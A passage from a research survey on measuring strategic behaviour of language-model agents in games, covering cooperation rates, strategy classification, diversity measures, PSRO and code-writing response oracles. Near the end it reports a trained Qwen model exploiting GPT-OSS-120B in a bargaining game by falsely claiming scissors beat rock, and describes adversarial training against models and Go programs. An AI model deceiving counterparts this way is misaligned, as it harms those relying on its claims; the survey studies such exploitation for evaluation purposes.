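| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, mostly against fixed rules | 99% | 16% | 33% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly against fixed rules | 99% | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini, "LLM Showdown" | 100% | 47% | 32% | 16% |
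| Gemini 2.5 Flash, "LLM Showdown" | 99% | 9% | 16% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, "LLM Showdown" | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% |

All three models almost always kept cooperating after both players had cooperated, so they differed only after a player had defected. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving, and Gemini was usually the least.

These rates also depend on the pool. GPT-4o mini had the same prompt and the same chance of another round in both tournaments, yet it forgave exploitation three times as often in the Showdown, where most opponents were language models. This is possibly because the rates take only the previous round into account. A model might forgive an isolated defection but not a repeated one, and opponents differ in how often they defect repeatedly. Willis and colleagues avoided this problem for strategies written as programs by testing every program on the same set of histories.

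Conditional rates can also correct a misleading average. GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time in the shortest matches, which had a 75% chance of ending after each round. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this as a collapse into unconditional cooperation, but the model cooperated only 17% of the time after being exploited, about the same as before. The 17% figure comes from only about six cases, because most matches ended before the model could retaliate.

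#### Newer models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven companies, including several released in early 2026, on 38 games. For the games that involve cooperation, Affonso reports two conditional rates instead of four:

| Model | Cooperation after the opponent cooperated | Cooperation after the opponent defected |
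|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso likens the Claude models to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger. Two rates are not enough to establish this, because the two strategies differ only in what they do after a round in which they defected and the opponent cooperated, and the first column combines these cases with those that follow mutual cooperation. Part of the gap also comes from the tenth and last round, in which Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. An agent that always returns cooperation except in round ten scores at most 8/9, or 89%, in the first column.

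Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after its opponent defected than after its opponent cooperated, which according to Affonso matches no known strategy. However, a weak form of win-stay, lose-shift could produce this pattern. When an agent usually defects, most of its rounds follow one in which it either exploited a cooperating opponent or both players defected. Win-stay, lose-shift defects again in the first case and cooperates in the second. Reporting the cooperation rate after each of the four combinations of the players' previous moves would show whether this is the explanation.

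### Classifying play as a known strategy

Another way to describe behaviour is to train a classifier to recognise known strategies, then apply it to language models' moves. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, did this with four strategies: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. They generated artificial matches between these strategies, some without errors and some with 5% random errors, and trained several classifiers to identify the strategy from the sequence of moves. On the matches with errors, the most accurate classifier was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order, which was right about 94% of the time.

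They then applied it to ten-round matches between language models, keeping only matches where its confidence was above 90% for both players. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most common labels were always-cooperate (32%) and win-stay, lose-shift (30%). Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (47%) and GPT-4o (34%). Mistral Large's labels were fairly evenly mixed, with tit-for-tat the most common (30%). They write in the conclusion that Llama often defaults to always-defect, which conflicts with these results.

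The percentages are shares of labels, and one match can receive several labels because Huynh and colleagues count every strategy that fits the moves. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit always-cooperate, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift, while mutual defection from the start fits only always-defect. A model that fully cooperated with its opponent in half its matches and fully defected with it in the other half would therefore get three cooperative labels for every always-defect label, making its always-defect share 25% instead of 50%. A high share of always-cooperate may also just mean that the model's opponents never defected.

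#### Prompt language

The study's results on prompt language are inconsistent. In the main text, Arabic prompts produced the most always-defect labels, followed by Vietnamese, while English prompts favoured win-stay, lose-shift. In the appendix, English produced the most always-defect labels and Vietnamese the most always-cooperate. The appendix may use the classifier's labels without the extra labels for ambiguous matches. If so, the ranking of languages depends on the labelling method.

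Direct measurements of cooperation are better evidence that the prompt's language affects how agents play. In a three-player public goods game, English prompts led to more cooperation than Vietnamese ones, by up to 29 percentage points when the prompt described the agents as cooperative. GPT-4o's cooperation differed the most between the two languages, while Mistral Large's hardly changed. Prompting the same model in a second language may therefore add a new strategy to the pool, depending on the model.

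#### Play that fits none of the labels

The classifier has no label for strategies outside the four it was trained on. Huynh and colleagues set low-confidence matches aside for later study, so a model with an unfamiliar strategy may drop out of the results or get a wrong label with high confidence. Grim trigger, for example, is not one of the four strategies, but it makes exactly the same moves as tit-for-tat against always-defect. The 94% accuracy doesn't cover such cases, because every test match came from strategies in the training data. Running the classifier on strategies left out of training would show how often it mislabels them with high confidence.

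### How alike different companies' models play

Affonso found that cooperation rates among the 25 models ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85 and competitiveness scores only from 0.28 to 0.38. A pool of these models could therefore be varied in a social dilemma but nearly uniform in an auction.

A model's developer did not reliably predict how often it cooperated. Anthropic's four strongest models all cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time. But OpenAI's rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, which is close to the 8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google's rate rose to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash.

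Some of the differences may come from the opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played both one another and fixed rules, whereas nine frontier models, including the four strongest Claude models, played only fixed rules, with one trial per pairing and game. The two Claude Haiku models, in the first group, cooperated about 40% of the time. An agent that reciprocates cooperates less when it meets more defectors, so the 30-point gap between Haiku and the stronger Claude models may be partly due to their different opponents. The choice of opponents isn't needed to explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because it defected even against opponents that had just cooperated.

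*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) also found similarities between models from different companies. Against simple programmed opponents, GPT 5.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models reached a nearly optimal win rate sooner than people did. The win rate of GPT OSS 120B, another OpenAI model, fell as play went on.

### Counting strategies by their payoffs

Payoff measures ask how many strategies matter to a player who wants to win. The simplest counts the agents in the support of the equilibrium, meaning those with a positive probability. This treats an agent with a 1% share the same as one with a 98% share. The effective number of strategies takes the shares into account:

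*N* = exp(*H*), where *H* is the entropy of the equilibrium mixture, calculated with natural logarithms.

If *k* agents have equal shares, *N* is *k*. The three Go programs discussed earlier have equilibrium shares of 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%, which gives 2.46 effective strategies. The mixed equilibrium of tit-for-tat and always-defect, with shares of 1/17 and 16/17, gives only 1.25.

However, this number can count the same strategy twice. Rock-paper-scissors has three effective strategies, but if the pool contains two copies of rock that split its one-third probability equally, the number rises to 3.78, even though the second copy adds no new way to play.

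#### Transitive and cyclic parts

A pool can also contain many agents that differ only in strength. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Let *φ*(*a*, *b*) be *a*'s lead over *b*, such as its win rate minus 50%. Then

*φ*(*a*, *b*) = *f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*) + *c*(*a*, *b*).

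Here *f* is a rating, and *c* is whatever the ratings leave unexplained. Each agent's values of *c* average to zero over the pool, so an agent that does better against one opponent than the ratings predict must do worse than predicted against another. When every agent has equal weight, *f*(*a*) is *a*'s average lead.

For the Go programs, with a match against one's own copy counted as a draw, the ratings are 10 points for AlphaGo's policy version, 3.3 for its value version and −13.3 for Zen:

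| Pairing | Lead of the first program | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 20 | −6.7 | 26.7 |
| Policy version against Zen | 50 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Zen against value version | 10 | −16.7 | 26.7 |

The cyclic part accounts for 71% of the sum of the squared leads, so results between these programs depend mostly on which programs play each other. The split depends on the pool because each rating is an average over the programs in it. Adding a second copy of Zen increases the cyclic part of the value version's lead over the policy version from 26.7 to 40 points.

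#### Effective diversity

Balduzzi and colleagues defined effective diversity to measure how much the agents in the equilibrium exploit one another:

*d* = Σ_*a*,*b* *σ*(*a*) *σ*(*b*) max(*φ*(*a*, *b*), 0).

Each pair contributes the winner's lead, weighted by the chance that the two agents meet. Agents outside the equilibrium contribute nothing, so adding agents that lose in new ways doesn't increase diversity. Adding copies of an agent doesn't change the result either. With leads of 50 points, rock-paper-scissors has an effective diversity of 0.167, with or without a second rock. The Go programs score 0.047 because their leads are smaller and their shares are less even. If one agent beats all the others, *d* is zero.

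Most games in which people would deploy language models are not zero-sum, so the definition needs an adjustment. *Pick Your Battles* (2021) first subtracts the average payoff at equilibrium from every entry in the table. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, this gives 0.28 points at the mixed equilibrium and zero at both pure ones, so the result depends on which equilibrium is chosen. The adjusted measure also no longer reflects only exploitation, because a quarter of the 0.28 comes from two copies of tit-for-tat cooperating with each other.

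*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) notes that no definition of diversity is generally accepted and proposes combining behaviour and payoffs. In *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021) use determinantal point processes, a mathematical tool that favours sets of dissimilar items. An evaluator who wants to know whether a pool would expose weaknesses should look at behaviour as well as payoffs. In the pool of models A to D, no payoff measure would have distinguished grim trigger from always-cooperate.

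### Are cycles commonest at middling skill?

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued that the games people enjoy have a common shape. Players of middling skill have many styles that beat one another in cycles. Near the top, few styles remain and skill decides most matches. There are also few styles near the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everybody. A drawing with skill as the height and the number of cyclic strategies as the width looks like a spinning top.

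Part of the argument is a proof that long cycles exist. If players can exchange *n* bits of information through their moves while either player can still win or lose, one can construct 2*ⁿ* strategies with any pattern of wins and losses among them. Each strategy uses its opening moves to identify itself, then wins or loses on purpose according to a fixed table. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 such strategies, and Go allows at least 1,000 bits. But nobody would enter these strategies in a tournament, and the proof doesn't show that cycles are most common at middle levels of skill.

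The evidence for the shape comes from experiments on nine games. For most of them, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents from search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. They solved for the equilibrium, put its agents in the top cluster, removed them, and repeated this with the rest. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at medium strength. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in Chinese chess, using the ratings of human players.

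The cluster sizes depend partly on how Czarnecki and colleagues sampled agents, and they acknowledge that their method does not guarantee an even spread. The pattern also did not hold in Blotto, a game about dividing forces between battlefields, where the clusters kept growing towards the top. They studied only two-player zero-sum games, so their results don't show whether bargaining or pricing games have this shape.

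There seems to be no direct test on language-model agents. The closest is *Who is a Better Player* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which had 20 models play five board games and looked for cycles of wins. It found 93 cycles in Gomoku, 79 each in Reversi and tic-tac-toe, and 8 in chess, but did not compare different levels of skill.

Many of these loops could be due to chance, because each pair of models played only three times per game. If all 20 models were equally good and no match ended in a draw, about 285 of the 1,140 possible trios, or a quarter, would form a loop. Chess probably had fewer loops because most of its matches were draws, which Zhou and colleagues left out of the diagram. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also studies loops, but in the preferences of language models acting as judges.

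A proper test would need several differently prompted agents at each level of strength, and enough matches per pair to distinguish a real cycle from chance. If language models follow the pattern, a pool of only the strongest models would make a game look more transitive than it is for the wider range of agents that people deploy.

### How similar opponents make a weak strategy look dominant

If 15 opponents play alike, a strategy that outscores its rivals against all of them has passed little more than one test. Suppose that every agent's payoff against each of the 15 is within *δ* of its payoff against the first. If *a* leads *b* by more than 2*δ* against the first opponent, it must also lead against the other 14, so playing those matches adds no information about which agent is better.

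Three of the models in Affonso's study, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, come from two companies and two generations, but all three usually defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns a player at least 1 point less than defecting in the current round. If GPT-5 Mini follows its two published rates, cooperating with it also raises the chance that GPT-5 Mini will cooperate in the next round by 8 percentage points, which is worth about 0.3 points. The effect is smaller with the other two models. Always-defect is therefore the best reply to all three, and an evaluator who used only these opponents would call it dominant.

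Defection would no longer be dominant if the pool included Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperating with it raises the chance that it cooperates in the next round by 88 percentage points. That increase is worth at least 2.6 payoff points, while cooperating gives up at most 2. Adding one opponent that behaves differently is therefore more informative here than adding any number of models that usually defect.

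A pool with more independent opponents is also more likely to expose a weakness. If one in five plausible opponents would expose it, ten unrelated opponents would all miss it 11% of the time. If the ten belong to two families whose members play alike, that chance rises to 64%. An evaluator can look for such families by comparing the columns of the payoff table, where similar opponents produce similar numbers.

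A pool with varied columns can still lack important strategies. In a pool of only rock and paper, paper is dominant and effective diversity is zero, just as if no strategy could beat paper. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that looks dominated, as rock does here, may belong to a cycle that the evaluator has only partly seen.

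## Searching for strategies outside the pool

An evaluator can complete a pool of rock and paper by adding scissors, but nobody can list every way to negotiate or set prices. Researchers therefore automate the search for strategies that do well against the pool, either by training a program to beat its agents or by having a language model write one.

### Exploitability and its lower bound

Suppose everyone uses the mixture *σ*, and one player may switch to any strategy the game allows. The most that player can gain is

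max_*a* *u*(*a*, *σ*) − *u*(*σ*, *σ*),

where *a* ranges over all possible strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, this gain is the exploitability of *σ*, because whatever the best reply wins, *σ* loses. An evaluator with a fixed pool can only take the maximum over the agents in it, and that can't be larger than the maximum over everything. The gain found in a pool is therefore a lower bound on the true gain. At an equilibrium of the meta-game the bound is zero by definition, however weak the agents are. In the Michigan bargaining study, for example, o3-mini's regret was almost zero until R-NaD joined the pool.

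In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) measured how much of a player's weakness a match against a strong opponent can fail to reveal. They trained a player for Leduc poker, a six-card game small enough for a computer to find the exact best response. With the average results from the two seats added together, a near-equilibrium opponent won 1.44 points from this player, a program trained to exploit the player won 4.46, and the exact best response won 4.78. The near-equilibrium opponent was much stronger than the player but revealed only 30% of the player's weakness, because equilibrium play protects against losses and does not adapt to an opponent's mistakes.

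Different search methods also miss different weaknesses. In a simplified version of Texas hold'em, Timbers and colleagues compared their trained exploiter with an older method that looks a few moves ahead using a hand-written poker rule. Against a player that always calls, the older method found 99% of the exploitability and the trained exploiter found 69%. Against a player that moves at random, the older method found 65% and the trained exploiter found 99%. Each result is a lower bound on the player's exploitability, so an evaluator can run both methods and keep the larger result.

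### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combined this kind of search with the meta-game. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts from a small pool, which can be a single agent that moves at random. An "oracle" here is any procedure that returns a good reply to a given mixture. The method repeats four steps:

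1. Solve the current meta-game for an equilibrium mixture.
2. Train a new agent against opponents drawn from that mixture, so that it approximates a best response.
3. Add the new agent to the pool and simulate the missing matches.
4. Stop if the new agent gains less than a chosen threshold over the equilibrium payoff. Otherwise, return to step 1.

#### One round in the prisoner's dilemma

Take the ten-round pool of tit-for-tat and always-defect, and suppose step 1 returns the equilibrium in which everyone plays tit-for-tat and earns 30. The best response plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, when its opponent can no longer retaliate. This "last-round defector" earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, a gain of 2. The enlarged table is:

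| Row agent's total over ten rounds | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect | Against last-round defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 27 |
| Always-defect | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Last-round defector | 32 | 9 | 28 |

Universal tit-for-tat is no longer an equilibrium. Everyone can now use the last-round defector and earn 28 each. A second search then finds an agent that defects from round nine and earns 30 against the last-round defector, again a gain of 2. If step 1 always returns the equilibrium with the highest payoff, each new agent starts defecting one round earlier than the last. After nine additions, the only equilibrium is universal always-defect, in which each player earns 10.

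The conclusion therefore depends on the stopping threshold. An analyst who ignores gains below 3 points stops at the first step and reports that cooperation is stable, while one who ignores only gains below 1 point ends up reporting that everyone defects. The conclusion also depends on the starting equilibrium. A search that begins from universal always-defect stops immediately because no rule earns more than 10 against always-defect.

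Last-round defection occurs in practice. In Affonso's ten-round matches, Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the final round. But the chain depends on players knowing which round is last, so it would not start this way if matches ended at random.

#### Progress is not guaranteed

With exact best responses, the method eventually reaches an equilibrium of the full game if there are two players and finitely many strategies. In the worst case it has to add every strategy first, as in rock-paper-scissors. Along the way, a larger pool can give a worse answer. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with a symmetric game of four strategies:

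| Row player's payoff | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strategy 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Strategy 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

If an analyst adds the strategies in numerical order, each new strategy after the first is strictly dominant in the pool. But the gain from switching to strategy 4 rises from 3 to 4 to 5, then drops to zero when that strategy joins the pool. Strategy 3 is dominant in the pool of three, yet it is the most exploitable of the first three equilibria. PSRO would avoid the problem here because strategy 4 is already the best response to strategy 1.

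The equilibrium is not always the best mixture to train against. Lanctot and colleagues argue that replies to it can become too specialised, so one of their versions of PSRO gives every agent in the pool a minimum probability during training. In a laser-tag game, pairs of agents that had learned in separate training runs scored 34% to 72% less than pairs that had learned together. With a faster approximation of PSRO, the gap was 5% to 15%. Wellman and colleagues report in their survey that in one simple auction game, even adding random strategies could speed up the search considerably.

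#### The cost of one more agent

Adding an agent to the pool requires training it and running new matches. A 16th agent adds 16 profiles to a two-seat meta-game and 816 to a four-seat one. At 100 matches per profile, the four-seat game needs another 81,600 matches. Far fewer are enough to test whether the new agent breaks the existing equilibrium, and the evaluator needs most of the 81,600 only if it does.

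### A language model that writes the reply

Training a neural network for step 2 can take millions of matches and produces a strategy that nobody can read. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro write each new agent as a Python program. The prompt contained the rules of the game and either the code of the opponents in the current equilibrium or a summary of how they play. The researchers ran 20 rounds of search and compared three ways of using the model:

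- In the single-attempt version, the first program enters the pool.
- In the revision version, the model rewrites a program that loses to the current mixture, up to ten times.
- In the evolutionary version, a system called AlphaEvolve has the model modify many programs in parallel and favours those that score best against the mixture.

#### Rock-paper-scissors

The first test was a match of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors. Random throws are unexploitable but win nothing from predictable opponents. The researchers entered each method's final equilibrium mixture against 43 hand-written programs, mostly from old competitions, which had played no part in the search:

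| Player | Average result | Largest loss to one program |
|---|---|---|
| Code, single attempt, no information on opponents | 135 | 614 |
| Code, single attempt | 130 | 67 |
| Code, revised | 160 | 38 |
| Code, evolved | 51 | 25 |
| PSRO with a trained neural network | −109 | 423 |
| Regret minimiser trained by self-play | 165 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 27B choosing every throw | 193 | 67 |

All the code-writing versions did better on average than PSRO with a neural network, but that baseline was weak. It did worse than a player that throws at random, which breaks even on average against every opponent. The regret minimiser, another trained baseline, beat the revised code on both measures.

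The evidence that evolution produced the least exploitable code is also weak. The evolved code's largest loss varied widely between runs, and the score of a single match has a standard deviation of about 26 points from chance alone. The effect of information about opponents is much clearer. Without that information, the model wrote programs that did well on average but lost 614 points to one opponent.

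Code does require much less computation. Gemma had to choose each of the 1,000 throws in a match separately, whereas the revision version needs at most 220 drafts for a whole search, after which its programs play with almost no further computation.

#### Poker

In the second test, each match was 100 hands of Leduc poker:

| Player | Against a near-equilibrium player | Against always-call | Against always-fold |
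|---|---|---|---|
| Code, single attempt | −19.6 | 99.7 | 41.0 |
| Code, revised | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 |
| Code, evolved | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 |
| PSRO with a trained neural network | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 |
| Near-equilibrium player | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 |

Here, more thorough search clearly produced safer play. The evolved code also won far more from an opponent that always calls than the near-equilibrium player did. Hennes and colleagues treat the loss of 4.4 as the code's exploitability within this set of opponents, but its true exploitability could be much higher. The only strong opponent in the set plays a fixed near-equilibrium strategy, and an opponent of that kind exposed just 30% of the weakness in the experiment by Timbers and colleagues.

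#### What readable code allows

An evaluator can look for weaknesses in a program without playing a match. The best rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next throw, giving by far the most weight to those that have recently been right. It then plays the throw that beats the prediction, and chooses at random mainly to break ties. An opponent could run a copy of the program on the same history and anticipate many of its throws. None of the 43 test programs had a copy to run, so the program could lose by much more to an opponent that had one than it did in the tests.

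The comments in the code are a less reliable guide to how a program plays than the code itself. The introductory comment in the best poker program describes a single "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent. But the program sets up no such parameter at the start, and the function described as adjusting it only records which seat the program has. The program actually estimates how often the opponent folds and picks the action with the highest expected value.

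### Prompts as moves

Before researchers had language models write whole strategies, they searched over the instructions given to the models. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) treats a conversation as a game tree. At each turn, a player chooses an instruction, such as a tone of voice or a style of argument, and a language model writes the message. Another model call estimates the final outcome's value to each side. A standard solver can compute an equilibrium if the list of instructions is finite and the number of messages is limited.

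They tested this on trading fruit, scheduling meetings and debating, using Google's PaLM 2 models. In the fruit game, a player facing an unguided model gained 0.038 by switching from no guidance to the solver's advice. When both players followed the advice, switching to any other listed instruction gained at most 0.009. In debates, the corresponding gains were 0.106 and 0.024. The second number in each pair is again a lower bound on the possible gain, because it covers only the listed instructions and a player could do something else.

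Gemp and colleagues then used PSRO to lengthen the list. The fruit game started with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and no particular tone, and "submissive" had the highest probability in the first equilibrium. In each round, the researchers sampled new instructions and kept the one that earned the most against the current mixture. Three rounds added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". The search showed that an expert's initial list can be incomplete, but it explored only tones, so it would not have found, for example, a player that lies about how much fruit it has. The researchers also warn that the game trees take a great deal of computation to build, because every branch requires a call to the model.

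### Blind spots in what a model proposes

If the same language model writes the attacks and the defences, any strategy it never generates will be missing from both. The search will then stop finding gains even though an outsider could still find one. The poker results are direct evidence of such gaps, because all three code-writing versions still lost to a near-equilibrium player after 20 rounds. The full game therefore contained a reply that the search had not found or had not countered.

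*LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2026) describes a more obvious gap. It simulates nine farming households along the Amu Darya river in Central Asia over 100 years. Upstream farmers take water first, and each farmer decides every year how many fields to irrigate. In one version, language models worked out what game the farmers were playing and then chose their strategies. The models usually reduced the decision to "high" or "low" irrigation. Even when the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 10, they never chose 0 for "low", so farmers kept paying to irrigate fields that had no water and went deeply into debt.

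In a second version, an expert replaced the game with one that allowed every number from 0 to 10 and made payoffs depend on each household's budget, and a conventional solver found the equilibrium. The worst-off household ended about 250 units in debt, compared with 3,874 in several runs of the first version. The missing zero was probably a major cause of the difference, but the comparison does not separate its effect from that of the budget change. Shi and colleagues could have tested the effect of the zero by adding only that option to the language model's own game.

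A different model, a trained network or a person might fill such gaps, but more prompting of the same model may not. Bergemann and colleagues note that methods that leave a model's weights unchanged can improve its negotiating only as far as its underlying strategic reasoning allows. This limit can be harder to see in familiar games. Rock-paper-scissors competitions are well documented, and Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini had probably seen strategies for the game in its training data. Success at that game is weaker evidence of how a model would perform in a new kind of market, where it has little to recall.

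A search can also have the wrong target. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites a program for social dilemmas, and all agents run the same version. This can find a program that works well when every agent uses it. An evaluator who wants to know whether agents would keep using it would have to search for a different program that earns more for one agent while the others run the original.

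### Agents trained to beat a particular model

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, carried out such a search against language models. In their game, two players divide ten coins. In each round, the player with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sees only its own hand, sends one message, and then proposes how many coins to take. Each averages 50 points per round if all the coins always go to whoever values them more, and 27.5 if both players always demand everything.

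The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one, and its reward rose as its opponent's fell. For example, it falsely claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore have more of the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano showed a similar pattern.

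Both targets used low reasoning effort, and neither is close to the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger model should notice that rock beats scissors, though it may have subtler weaknesses. No one seems to have published an attempt to train an agent against a current leading model in a mixed-motive game. Such training requires thousands of matches, which the model's provider would have to allow.

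A best response does not always harm its target. Piche and colleagues also trained an agent with Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how the agent's moves affect its opponent's later choices. The resulting agent behaved much like tit-for-tat, and a new agent trained to maximise its own reward against it learned to cooperate. In games that are not zero-sum, an evaluator should therefore report both the best response's reward and its effect on the target's reward.

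The failure to exploit this agent is fairly good evidence that it is hard to exploit, because the same kind of training had succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B. A stronger learner or a longer search might still succeed. Advantage Alignment was also unreliable in training, with two of the eight runs ending in greedy play.

Specialised training can also produce a strong new entrant for a bargaining pool. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as a buyer on 802 products, always against the same seller. The model first learned to open with very low offers, then went through a period when many deals failed, and finally learned to persuade the seller. The trained buyer took more of the surplus than frontier models over ten times its size, and it also did well against stronger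 sellers it had not met in training. A payoff table of general-purpose models would not have included this buyer. But the study covers only half a round of PSRO, because nobody then trained a seller against the new buyer.

### What it means when the search stops

When a search finds no further gain, the agents may be close to equilibrium or the search may be too weak, and the payoff table is the same in both cases. For instance, the version of Code-Space Response Oracles that revises programs stops rewriting a program as soon as it breaks even with the current mixture. In a symmetric zero-sum game, breaking even gives no evidence that the mixture can be exploited, even though another revision might have beaten it.

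An evaluator can test the search on a target whose weakness is known. The program that Timbers and colleagues trained found 93% of the exploitability in Leduc poker, which gives some reason to trust it in games of similar size. For a language model, the evaluator could instruct a copy to accept any offer above a secret price and see whether the search finds that price. If the search misses this planted weakness, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that none exist.

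Another good test is to fix one weakness and search again. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an adversary that beat the Go program KataGo, protected KataGo against it, and then trained a second adversary that beat the protected version. A human amateur could beat an adversary that beats KataGo, so an exploiter can be a poor player in general. An exploiter that comes last in a tournament might still be the most informative entry in the pool.

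How hard an agent is to exploit also matters, because exploitability alone gives the same score to a chess program that loses only to one brilliant line of play and one that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training an exploiter needs. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a related measure for an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Exploiters won about 1 unit per round from an early version of the agent but only about 0.25 from later ones. The later versions were harder to exploit, at least by that method, but they had not reached equilibrium because the exploiters still won.
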